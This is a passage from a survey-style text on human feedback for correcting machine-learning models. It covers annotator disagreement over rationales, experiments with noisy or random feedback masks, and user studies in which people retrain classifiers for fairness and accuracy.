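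Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, asked whether reasons differ between groups of people. They analysed annotations from 744 people, divided into six groups by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or White). One person from each group labelled each text and marked the evidence for the label. The texts came from two collections of reviews and the common-sense questions in CoS-E.

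The researchers compared rationales only on the 522 of 1,243 texts that all six people labelled the same way. On average, White annotators' rationales were the most similar to those of other groups, and young Black annotators' were the least similar, especially on the reviews. The rationales of 16 language models generally matched those of older and White annotators best. A developer who checked a model only against those annotators' rationales would therefore overestimate how well it matched everyone else's. Corrections meant to make a model fairer can conflict for similar reasons.

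The study shows less about the cause of these differences, because only one person per group annotated each text and the researchers could not compare two young Black annotators on the same text. Members of that group may share a distinct view of the evidence, or they may vary more among themselves. The differences between groups were also small compared with the general mismatch between models and people. The average F1 score between a model's rationale and a person's was 0.29, and the best- and worst-matched groups differed by about 0.05.

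Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found lower agreement on the common-sense questions than on one of the review collections, and suggest that common sense depends on a person's background. Chiang and Lee found the opposite pattern and gave the opposite explanation. The studies used different people and measures. Chiang and Lee also chose only questions with unambiguous answers and told workers the answers. How much people agree about common sense may depend largely on which questions they get.

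### Mistakes and legitimate differences

A person who marks only the first word of every text is making a mistake, but Priya and Tom are not. An agreement score does not distinguish between the two cases, so researchers need other evidence.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports an expert review of 597 HateXplain posts on which a model disagreed with the recorded label. Two researchers judged that the label was at fault in 335 of them (56%). Some of these faults look like plain errors, such as "normal" labels on posts that insulted a group's identity. Others were inconsistent boundaries between "hateful" and "offensive", where reasonable people may differ. The review covered labels, and a similar review of rationales would be harder because a text can contain more than one good reason for its label.

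DeYoung and colleagues distinguish a sufficient rationale, which contains enough evidence for the label, from a comprehensive one, which contains all of it. If a review condemns a film in three separate phrases and two annotators each mark a different one, both rationales may be sufficient even though their IoU is 0. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues give the example of a question that asks where people would stand in a line outside. Everyone may agree that the answer is a bus depot, but one person may mark "people standing" and another "a line outside".

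People may also differ in stable ways. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained each decision. Kappa for the labels ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 between pairs of annotators. The researchers converted each label and explanation into a list of numbers, removed as much of the sentences' own influence as they could, and trained a classifier to recognise the annotator. The classifier was right 57.3% of the time from one explanation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time from the averaged numbers for 50 explanations.

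Carelessness alone would not produce such a recognisable pattern, but part of the pattern is writing style. A simpler classifier that used features such as length and the use of negation was right 50.2% of the time from a single explanation, so the annotators may differ more in how they write than in what they count as evidence. Stability rules out random error, but it doesn't show that a difference is legitimate, because a person can be consistently wrong.

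Even when everyone gives the same rationale, it may not contain their real reasons. Tan cites psychology research that found people's reports of their own thinking can be highly inaccurate. In admissions decisions, for example, people can use legitimate information to justify a preference based on race. Tan therefore argues against treating human explanations as another set of uniform labels.

### Corrections without a single right answer

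A test with simulated "perfect" corrections assumes that there is one right mask. This is reasonable for a planted square and for the box task of Pesenti and colleagues, where a face has a definite position. But the 7 that Priya and Tom marked has at least two acceptable masks. If an experiment used Priya's as the ground truth, half of Tom's marks would count as errors, and a method that penalised everything she left unmarked would push the model away from evidence that Tom considers good. Their masks could be averaged or otherwise combined, but someone would still have to decide what the combination should mean.

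Priya and Tom agree much more about what is irrelevant. Each left 724 pixels unmarked, and 694 of these are the same, for an IoU of 694/754, or 0.92. A grey square in the corner would fall in that shared area. This is another reason to ask people what a model should ignore, as Schramowski and colleagues did with the agar. However, the IoU is high partly because the background is large, and people may leave a pixel unmarked without judging it irrelevant.

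None of these datasets records whether several people would independently mark the same reasons in a model's explanation as wrong. The closest evidence is a small study by Muscato and colleagues, in which five people rated a model's rationales for 40 posts and generally agreed little. One post joked that girls joining the Boy Scouts could bring the boys sandwiches. When rating the plausibility of the model's highlights from 1 to 5, two people gave a 4 and the others gave a 3, a 2 and a 1. Some of them would probably have corrected that explanation and others would have confirmed it. They agreed more on a post with an explicit slur, where four people gave a 4 and one gave a 3.

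Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean low accuracy, even when there is only one right answer. Suppose two people each judge 90% of pixels correctly and make their errors independently. They will agree on 82% of pixels. If half of the pixels are truly evidence, their kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are, kappa falls to 0.25, although each person is still 90% accurate. The marks themselves also become less reliable, because about two thirds of the pixels each person marks are then false alarms.

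High agreement doesn't prove that feedback is accurate. If a model correctly labels an image "7" but its explanation highlights a square rather than the digit, two people who both confirm the explanation agree perfectly, yet both have missed that the model's reason was wrong.

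## What simulated mistakes in corrections do to a model

A mistake in a correction matters only if it makes the retrained model worse. Researchers can measure this without recruiting anyone by generating perfect feedback masks with a program, adding known errors to them, and comparing the models trained on each set. The same mistake can do almost no damage with one correction method and a great deal with another. In a few experiments, uninformative masks worked about as well as correct ones.

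### Half a mask and a misplaced mask

Friedrich and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind, on six correction methods. Three were the gradient penalty (RRR), HINT and counterexamples. The other three are penalties that measure reliance on a marked region differently from RRR. RRR-G uses Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse saliency map from a network's last convolutional layer. RBR uses influence functions, which estimate how changing a training example would change the model. CDEP splits the network's output into the contributions of the marked region and the rest of the image.

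They used the digits and the clothing images with grey squares in the corners, and gave every training image a mask. A correct mask covered the whole square or, for HINT, the whole digit or garment. An incomplete mask covered half that region. An arbitrary mask was a 5-by-3-pixel rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge, chosen to avoid both the square and the object.

Without correction, the network scored 78.9% on the digits and 58.3% on the clothes. The table gives the average change in test accuracy over five runs, in percentage points.

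| Method | Digits, correct | Digits, incomplete | Digits, arbitrary | Clothes, correct | Clothes, incomplete | Clothes, arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| RRR-G | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| RBR | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
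| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

Incomplete masks weakened some methods much more than others. With half a mask, the gradient penalty kept 98% of its gain on the digits, while counterexamples kept about a third of theirs on the digits and an eighth on the clothes. RRR-G kept between half and two thirds, and RBR kept just over half on the clothes. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the methods are generally robust and describe incomplete and correct masks as "nearly on par for all methods", which is true of the gradient penalty on the digits but not of counterexamples. They do acknowledge the weakness of counterexamples, which they attribute to the strip of original shade left in every altered copy.

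Half a mask may be enough for the gradient penalty because each filter in the network's first layer covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. A filter that detects the square therefore responds to both halves of it at once, and penalizing one half weakens the whole response.

On the clothes, HINT gained 21 points when half of each garment was marked but nothing when the whole garment was marked. A worse mask should not help, so something besides mask accuracy must have affected the result.

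### Masks that point at nothing

An arbitrary mask contains no useful information, so Friedrich and colleagues expected it to leave accuracy unchanged. Accuracy stayed roughly the same for counterexamples and the gradient penalty. The gradient penalty's 3.3-point change is well within the variation between runs (standard deviation 6.4).

RBR's loss of 22.1 points probably reflects a collapse in some runs rather than a steady decline. The standard deviation was 39.6, about what five runs would give if two collapsed to guessing and the other three gained roughly nine points. Friedrich and colleagues also suspect a collapse and report that RBR's training was prone to crashing. RBR's accuracy hardly changed with empty masks, which mark no pixels. A person using RBR would therefore risk ruining the model by supplying useless masks, but not by supplying none.

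CDEP, by contrast, improved the model even when the corrections were wrong. On the digits it gained 17.8 points from masks that never touched the square, almost as much as from correct ones. It also gained an average of 3.5 points from empty masks, though with a standard deviation of 4.5. Friedrich and colleagues consider this a failed sanity check, because a method that improves a model regardless of what the person marks is not using the correction.

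"Robust" therefore describes very different results. The gradient penalty performed best, since it tolerated incomplete masks and was mostly unaffected by arbitrary ones. Even its figures are somewhat optimistic, because Friedrich and colleagues, like Dembinsky and colleagues, tuned each penalty on test images in which the shortcut was random.

The test also left out the most harmful kind of mistake, since no mask marked the strokes of the 7 as a wrong reason. Someone confident but mistaken about the evidence might draw such a mask. Ross and colleagues' experiment with coloured grids suggests what would happen, because a mask led the network to swap one valid rule for another. If the second rule had been a shortcut, the network would have learned to use it.

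Friedrich and colleagues gave every image in a run a mask of the same quality, so their results don't show how accuracy falls as the share of bad corrections rises from, say, 5% to 30%.

### Do the marks have to be right?

CDEP's result may not be specific to that method, because researchers had already found something similar in visual question answering, where a model receives a picture and a question about it. Such models often answer from the question's wording alone. If most training questions that begin "How many" have the answer "two", a model can answer "two" without using the picture. Developers tried to prevent this by training models to rely on the regions of the picture that people considered relevant, and accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CPv2, a dataset whose common answers differ between training and testing.

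Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, checked whether the people's marks had caused the improvement. They trained a model with HINT and with a related method, SCR, which penalises the model when an unimportant region influences the right answer more than an important one. They then repeated the training with random scores and with inverted marks, which gave the highest scores to the regions people had thought least relevant. The uncorrected model got 40.1% of test questions right.

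| Regions the model learned to use | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant (inverted marks) | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the four kinds of mark were not statistically significant. Models trained on relevant regions also had the same result as the others, either right or wrong, on about 90% of questions.

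Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning that the extra training objective stopped the model from fitting the training answers so closely. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. A looser fit helps on VQA-CPv2 because the common training answers are misleading in the test. On VQAv2, where the common answers stay the same, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

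To test this explanation, they dropped the marks and added a term that pushed the model's score for every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. The model reached 48.9% when they applied this crude penalty to only 1% of the training data.

People's marks did have some effect on which regions the models used. Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the region that most influenced each correct answer was among the three most relevant. Models trained on people's marks passed this check more often than the others, but HINT passed for only 30% of its correct answers and SCR for only 20%. The marks were too weak to change what most of the models' answers were based on, and the rise in accuracy had another cause.

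This is the strongest evidence that the content of a correction can matter less than supporters of corrections assume. When accuracy rises in other experiments after people correct a model, researchers can't attribute the gain to the corrections until they have also tried random ones.

### The quality of the "proper" marks

Comparing proper marks with random ones is only fair if the proper marks are accurate. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that in visual question answering they often are not. The models they study receive a list of objects detected in the picture by another program, which makes many mistakes. On GQA, a large set of questions written from templates, only 30% of the training questions came with all the visual information needed to answer them. If the detector has mistaken a cow for a horse, training the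 model to rely on that object can't teach it to recognise the cow.

The usual way of converting marks into training signals adds more errors. The software treats a detected object as relevant if it overlaps a marked region, whatever the object is. This rule gave an average of 5.4 relevant objects per question. When Reich and Schultz also required the object's name and attributes to match, only 2.6 remained, so more than half of the objects had been wrongly treated as relevant.

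The researchers repaired the training data by adding missing objects and correcting wrong names, then trained models with each matching rule. Compared with a model trained on the same data without the method, the table shows how much each method changed accuracy on questions whose common answers differ from those in training. AttAlign trains the model's internal attention weights to match the marks. VisFIS combines several training objectives.

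| Method | Ordinary data, all test questions | Repaired data, matching by location | Repaired data, matching by location and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +0.9 | +3.9 | +6.3 |
| AttAlign | −0.9 | +1.5 | +3.6 |
| HINT | −1.4 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| SCR | −0.3 | +1.4 | +1.8 |

The last two columns cover only test questions that the model had enough visual information to answer. Both use the same repaired data, so the difference between them comes from the accuracy of the marks. Better marks helped every method here, which would be hard to explain if the marks served only as regularisation. But HINT and SCR, the two methods Shrestha and colleagues tested, gained the least, at 0.7 and 0.4 points.

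*VisFIS* (2022) had already reported a gain of 6.98 points from its combined objectives on CLEVR-XAI, a dataset whose questions and relevance marks both come from a program. The best results come from marks of this kind, which may not be a coincidence. When Reich and Schultz repeated their analysis with marks from people, who had used a mouse to unblur the parts of a picture they needed to see, they found no consistent benefit from cleaner data. They draw no firm conclusion from this, because the available image labels covered only 80 kinds of object and the questions often called for common sense. Still, their reply to Shrestha and colleagues is more convincing for computer-generated marks than for human ones.

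### Expert masks on x-rays

A study of medical images found a similar result, though the evidence is weaker. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest x-rays taken from two views, front to back and back to front. In training, 90% of the images with pneumonia came from one view, and in the test the pattern was reversed. Experts drew boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

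The measure of performance was AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary network scored 0.20 because it had learned to recognise the view. The gradient penalty raised this only to 0.21. A method called ActDiff raised it to 0.68 by training the network to respond the same way to the full image and to a copy with the pixels outside the box shuffled.

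The overlap between ActDiff's saliency maps and the boxes fell from 0.05 to 0.02 on one measure, although the boxes were meant to draw the maps towards them. On both this task and a second x-ray task, the methods that improved the maps did not reliably improve the predictions. Maps and predictions did improve together on an artificial task in which the network counted crosses.

Viviano and colleagues did not train with random boxes, so they can't say whether wrong boxes would have worked as well. A result in their appendix suggests that wrong boxes might have. When they searched a wider range of settings, ActDiff scored 0.71 with a penalty weight of about one trillionth, which should give the penalty almost no influence. They suggest that small boxes make the penalty unusually strong. The improvement could also have come from another part of the training procedure and depended little on where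 the experts drew the boxes.

As in visual question answering, the benefit depended on a misleading training set. When both views were equally common among sick and healthy patients, ActDiff lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.60. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, found a smaller drop with perfect masks on clothing images. Their uncorrected network scored 87.7%, so the squares planted in the images can hardly have misled it. Marking the squares as irrelevant lowered accuracy to 85.5%, even though the saliency maps then overlapped the garments much more. An experimenter who sees accuracy fall with noisy masks therefore needs to check how much it falls with perfect ones.

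### Noise in guide maps and concept labels

More recent experiments vary the amount of error instead of comparing a few kinds of mask. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a network so that its saliency maps resemble a guide map, by default a greyscale copy of the image, which needs no human work. They added random noise to the guides in one test and replaced them with human-labelled ones in another. In both tests, they measured accuracy on three image collections that the network had not trained on.

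| Guide map | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale copy | 38.2% | 39.0% | 46.6% |
| With mild noise (standard deviation 0.01) | 38.0% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| With heavy noise (standard deviation 0.5) | 36.9% | 37.4% | 41.0% |
| Human-labelled | 40.2% | 45.4% | 56.8% |

Mild noise had almost no effect, while heavy noise lowered performance by an average of 2.9 points. Human-labelled guides raised it by an average of 6.2 points. Here, what a guide marked mattered more than how noisy it was. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) likewise reports that good masks improve performance on new data and poor masks reduce it.

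On the collection that the network had trained on, accuracy stayed between 99.3% and 99.8% with all four guides. A developer who tested only on such images would not have noticed that the guides were bad.

The noise in this experiment is also unusually mild. It changes each pixel independently, so neighbouring errors tend to cancel out and the outline of the object remains, whereas a person who marks the wrong object moves the whole outline.

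Mistakes in named concepts seem to do more harm. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) found that even moderate errors in the training labels for concepts made predictions less accurate and the concepts harder to interpret. The errors also reduced the benefit of correcting a concept later, as the radiologist did with the bone spur.

Most of the lost accuracy came from a small group of vulnerable concepts, which lost far more than the average. An overall error rate can therefore be misleading, because the same number of mistakes does different damage depending on which concepts they affect.

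*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) flipped each concept label at random with a probability of up to 0.4. It reports that accuracy dropped significantly on every dataset except AwA2 when models were trained with the standard loss.

Concept models are vulnerable to such errors because each image needs many labels. Furby and colleagues gave dermatology clinicians a model with 22 concepts. If each label in such a model had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, only about 10% of images would have a fully correct set (0.9²² ≈ 0.10). The final prediction also depends entirely on the concepts, whereas an image classifier given a bad mask can still learn from the whole image and the correct label.

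### When errors average out and when they accumulate

Random label flips weaken a signal without reversing it. Suppose a concept is present in a share *q* of some group of images, and annotators flip each label with probability *p*. The share labelled as having the concept is then

$$
q(1-p) + (1-q)p = p + (1-2p)\,q .
$$

A difference between two groups therefore shrinks to 1 − 2*p* times its original size. With 10% of labels flipped, 80% of the difference remains, and about 1.6 times as many examples would make up for the loss. With 40% flipped, only 20% remains, and it would take about 25 times as many. Random errors average out, but at high error rates this takes many more examples.

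If an annotator makes a systematic error, such as always recording scale on the skin as plaque, more labels only increase the model's confidence in the mistake.

Feedback masks follow a similar pattern. Suppose people correct 1,000 of the digit images, and every mask covers the square plus 16 stray pixels. If the stray marks fall at random, each of the 784 pixels receives about 20 of them. Each pixel in a corner also receives about 250 correct marks, because the square appears in each corner a quarter of the time. The penalty is then more than ten times as strong in the corners as elsewhere, and the stray marks weakly penalise the whole image. If everyone's stray marks on images of a 7 instead land on its top stroke, the masks for those hundred or so images will penalise the stroke as consistently as they penalise the square.

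Missed squares are less serious if people miss them at random. Friedrich and colleagues needed only a few dozen randomly chosen masks for the gradient penalty to overcome the square, so an annotator could miss most of the squares without much effect. However, they had 60,000 training images. When *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* reduced the number of images and masks together, the traditional penalties performed poorly. Misses are also more serious when everyone misses the same thing, as with the dark corners in the skin photographs, which nobody had marked.

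A false mark on good evidence is harder to undo than a wrong label. If one person labels a 7 as a 3, the correct labels on similar images counteract the mistake. The penalty term does not correct a wrong mark in this way, because images without marks add zero to it. Only the classification error can counteract a wrong mark, and only when the model needs the marked feature to get the answer right. While the grey square still reveals the digit, the model can stop using the top stroke with almost no increase in classification error. Wrong marks are therefore most dangerous when a shortcut is still available, which is when people are most likely to be correcting the model.

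Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, give a mathematical account that covers both the harm from wrong corrections and the surprising success of useless ones. They treat a correction as a constraint that narrows the set of models the software may choose from. Leaving out a small adjustment for the limited number of corrected examples, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

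$$
\text{err}(h) \le \text{err}(h^*_\tau) + 2R_n(H_\tau) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}} .
$$

Here *h* is the trained model and *n* is the number of labelled examples. $H_\tau$ is the set of models that violate the constraints by at most τ on average, and $h^*_\tau$ is the best model in that set. $R_n$ measures how flexible the set is, meaning roughly how well its models could fit random labels.

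Almost any constraint shrinks the set of models and so reduces the second term, which may be why random marks can help. A wrong constraint can also exclude the good models, which raises the first term. Pukdee and colleagues note that if τ is too small, the set may contain no good model. More labelled data shrinks the second term but not the first. By this reasoning, mistaken corrections are most likely to help overall when labels are scarce, and to do harm overall when labels are plentiful and the software enforces the corrections strictly.

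Human errors are probably more systematic than the simulated ones. In the face experiments of Pesenti and colleagues, false alarms clustered on the difficult images. People also tend to accept whatever a model highlights when its answer is correct, and a misleading saliency map can lead everyone who sees it to make the same mistake. Tests with random noise therefore probably underestimate the harm real mistakes do.

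Software can also turn a single mistake into a systematic one. If the plant physiologist in the sugar beet study had marked part of the leaf as irrelevant instead of the agar, every mask would have repeated the error, and collecting more samples would not have reduced its effect.

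## What happens when real users' corrections retrain a model

Retraining a model on real users' corrections often slightly lowers its accuracy on familiar data. Gains tend to appear on new kinds of data or in how evenly the model treats different groups, and they vary widely depending on whose corrections are used.

### Switching off what a network has learned

The clearest gains come from *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020), in which people corrected a model as a whole rather than its individual predictions. The study used small convolutional networks that classify text. Each network reduces a text to 30 numbers, called features, and each feature responds to certain short phrases. The software displayed a feature's phrases as a word cloud, and ten crowd workers said which class the cloud suggested. If the majority's answer differed from the class that the feature supported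 in the network, the software switched the feature off.

$$
p = \text{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)f + b\big)
$$

Here *f* is the list of 30 features, *W* holds the weight of each feature for each class, *b* holds one constant per class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. *Q* starts as a grid of ones with the same shape as *W*, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. Switching off a feature sets its column of *Q* to zero, so the feature can no longer affect any class. The researchers then retrained the final layer, *W* and *b*, on the original data.

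They first checked whether workers could tell good features from bad ones in a classifier of restaurant reviews. Removing the ten features that workers rated highest lowered the classifier's F1 score, averaged over the two classes, from 0.73 to 0.68, while removing the ten they rated lowest raised it to 0.74. The effect therefore depended on which features the workers chose as well as how many.

The same procedure failed on another type of network, a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text in both directions. Removing the ten best-rated features left its score at 0.80, and removing the ten worst-rated ones lowered it to 0.79. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the word clouds did not accurately show what this network's features did, and they also found a lot of overlap between the features. If they are right about the word clouds, the workers gave useless feedback because the explanations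 they saw were unfaithful.

In the main experiments, the workers voted to decide which features to switch off. One classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, partly using the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Gregg. Another classified clothing reviews as positive or negative. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, before and after the votes.

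| Classifier | Test data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity or atheism | Posts from the same newsgroups | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Christianity or atheism | Web pages about religion | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Positive or negative review | Clothing | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Positive or negative review | Music | 0.695 | 0.701 |

The names helped only on newsgroup posts, so removing them lowered the score by 2.5 points there and raised it by almost 7 on web pages. The review classifier had no such obvious shortcut. Workers disabled six of its features, including one that responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which are common in positive clothing reviews but don't indicate quality. This improved the score on music reviews by less than a point.

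### Right answers to the wrong question

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also used the votes to reduce gender bias. They measured one kind of bias as

$$
\text{FPED} = \sum_{t} \left|\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t\right|
$$

where FPR is the false positive rate and *t* stands for texts that mention men and texts that mention women. Suppose a classifier of abusive language wrongly flags 10% of all harmless texts, 20% of those that mention women and 5% of those that mention men. FPED is then 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. FNED is the same sum for false negatives, such as abusive texts that the classifier lets through.

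One classifier labeled short biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse, and the other labeled posts as abusive or not. The researchers told the workers firmly that gendered words should not count as evidence for either class. They later asked one annotator to apply a stricter rule and switch off every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word.

| | Uncorrected | Crowd votes | Strict rule |
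|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse: FPED | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Surgeon or nurse: FNED | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| Surgeon or nurse: F1 | 0.950 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| Abusive or not: FPED | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| Abusive or not: FNED | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |
| Abusive or not: F1 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.743 |

The votes greatly reduced bias in the first classifier but increased it in the second. In both cases, workers had kept features that mixed gender with real evidence, such as one that responded to "these girls are terrible". They were right that the phrase is abusive, but the interface only let them keep or discard whole features, so they couldn't keep the evidence without keeping gender too. With 12 other features switched off, the network probably relied more heavily on the mixed ones.

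The results of the stricter rule depended heavily on the instructions. For the biographies, it switched off 12 features on average, just above the 11.3 the votes removed, and reduced bias considerably more with almost no extra loss of accuracy. For the abusive posts, it switched off 18, and F1 fell by four points.

### A fix for one example that hurts others

Most interactive systems ask people to correct one prediction or one word at a time, and an edit that is right for the case on the screen can be wrong for the rest of the data. For example, a simple classifier of film reviews might add up the weights of the words it finds and call a review positive if the total is above zero. If "funny" has a weight of +2 and "long" has a weight of −1, a review that calls a film "not funny and far too long" scores +1 and is wrongly labeled positive. If a user deletes "funny" from the word list, the score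 falls to −1 and the user sees the error disappear. But a review that calls a film "funny, if a little long" also drops from +1 to −1, which creates a new error that the user doesn't see. If four in five reviews containing "funny" are positive, the edit can fix at most one in five of them and puts the rest at risk.

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, measured the effect of such edits. They recruited 25 people with experience or training in machine learning and gave each a classifier trained on 400 film reviews. Each participant went through 56 words, one at a time, and decided whether the classifier should use each one. For each word, the screen showed examples of its use and the classifier's F1 score with and without it. The software calculated these scores on a development set of 100 reviews and retrained the classifier whenever a participant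 removed a word. The researchers kept another 2,500 reviews for a final test.

The average F1 score rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on the final test. The drop was not statistically significant, so it is fair to conclude that the edits did not improve the model, even though participants had seen the score on their screens rise.

The small development set helps explain this. With 100 reviews, a gain of four points means about four more reviews classified correctly, and some edits will achieve that by luck. Someone who keeps the lucky edits and goes on to the next word gradually fits the classifier to those 100 reviews. A word's emotional tone influenced participants' decisions about three times as much as the score did, but they could not tell from either one how an edit would affect other reviews.

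Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations to see whether a more patient or consistent user would do better. Some simulated users followed the development score, some judged words by their tone, and some combined the two as the participants had. They kept editing until they had rejected 1,000 changes in a row. None of these approaches reliably improved results on new data, and neither did replacing single words with longer phrases, which would seem the natural way to handle "not funny". The edits helped slightly when the software had 500 texts and hurt slightly when it had 5,000. This fits the mathematical account by Pukdee and colleagues, in which a mistaken constraint does more harm as the number of labels grows. It may also explain why the email sorter of Kulesza and colleagues, which started with only ten labelled messages, improved with its users' edits.

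These results do not establish how useful corrections are in general. Participants saw no explanation of the classifier's predictions, and they had to judge words chosen by the software rather than look for faults themselves. The test reviews also came from the same source as the training reviews, so the test would not have shown a gain like the religion classifier's on web pages.

An older example is YourNews, a personalised news service described in *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007). It selected articles using a profile of each reader's interests, which the reader could view and edit. Ahn and colleagues expected editing to help, but every objective measure of performance, including the quality of the recommendations, was lower on average with the editable profiles, according to their finding as quoted in the blog post *Explicit vs. implicit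 data for news personalization* (2007). Readers knew their own interests better than anyone else did, so lack of expertise cannot explain the result, but they may not have known which words in a profile would find the articles they wanted.

### Half the participants made the loans less fair

Two related projects asked lay people to correct models that decide loan applications. The first, reported in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2021), used 1,000 real applications to build a model, holding back 300 to show to participants. The model used 26 attributes and treated foreign applicants worse than citizens. Its disparate impact, the acceptance rate of foreigners divided by that of citizens, was 0.718. Following US law, the researchers treat any value below 0.8 as discrimination.

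The 388 participants could see the weight of each attribute in each decision, mark the decision as fair or unfair, and change the weights. They had 20 minutes and were not told to look at nationality. The 230 who changed any weights did so for 3.7 applications on average.

The researchers averaged the weights that people had suggested for an application and recalculated the decision on that application, leaving the other decisions unchanged. Disparate impact rose to 0.814, just above the threshold. This shows that people fixed some of the decisions they reviewed, but not that a retrained model would treat new applicants more fairly.

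The researchers also built a separate model from each participant's average weights. Exactly half of these 230 models had a higher disparate impact than the original, with an average of 0.91, and half had a lower one, with an average of 0.63. The improvements were larger than the losses, but some probably overcorrected. The standard deviation in the higher half was 0.15, so a fair number of those models must have accepted foreigners more often than citizens, which the researchers still counted as an increase.

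Participants do not seem to have achieved the improvements by correcting the model's use of nationality. Those who raised disparate impact and those who lowered it did not differ significantly in the weights they suggested for nationality. They differed more on attributes such as the applicant's credit risk and the type of loan. As in the film-review example, editing one part of the model had effects elsewhere that the person could not see.

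### Retraining on judgments of fairness

Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, followed this up with a more complex model, built from decision trees, and a public dataset of loan applications with 49 attributes. In their first study, 58 lay users looked through 1,000 decisions and marked whichever they chose as fair or unfair. Forty-nine of the users also changed the weights of some attributes. The users did not see how their feedback affected the model.

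The researchers then retrained the model in three ways. The first put all the marked decisions into the training data, reversing the outcomes of those marked unfair. The second used only the decisions marked unfair, and the third added the users' weights to the first. The researchers tested each version on 30,000 other applications.

In the table, parity is the acceptance rate of the least accepted group divided by that of the most accepted group, so 1 is ideal. The equal-opportunity gap is the difference between groups in how often the model accepts applicants it should accept, so 0 is ideal.

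| | Original model | All marks | Unfair marks only | All marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.59% | 66.11% | 64.95% | 65.53% |
| Parity, gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Parity, marital status | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Parity, age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Equal-opportunity gap, gender | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Equal-opportunity gap, marital status | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
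| Equal-opportunity gap, age | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Both measures improved for every attribute, but mostly by very little. Other measures got worse, including one that compares how reliable the model's acceptances are for men and for women. Accuracy here means agreement with records of who had trouble repaying, and the users had been asked a different question, so the loss of accuracy does not by itself show that their feedback was bad.

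Taka and colleagues also trained a separate model for each user. With the unfair marks alone, about a quarter of users made gender parity worse in their own model, and most of them also worsened it for marital status or age. Some users' feedback improved none of the measures for any of the three attributes. The users' own age, gender and ethnicity did not explain the differences.

Many users probably had a goal that these measures do not capture. More users adjusted the weight of car ownership (39, mostly downwards) than that of any other attribute. Only 28 adjusted gender. Income and employment were also common choices, which suggests that many users judged a decision fair if the applicant could afford the loan.

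### Seeing the effect of each correction

Users in the first study couldn't see the results of their feedback, so the researchers ran a second study in which 66 people could. This time the software retrained the model after every piece of feedback and updated graphs of its accuracy and of two measures of group fairness. Participants could mark decisions only as unfair, change weights, and undo their last step. The table shows the results when the researchers later combined everyone's feedback in one model.

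| | Original model | Unfair marks | Unfair marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Parity, gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Parity, marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Parity, age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

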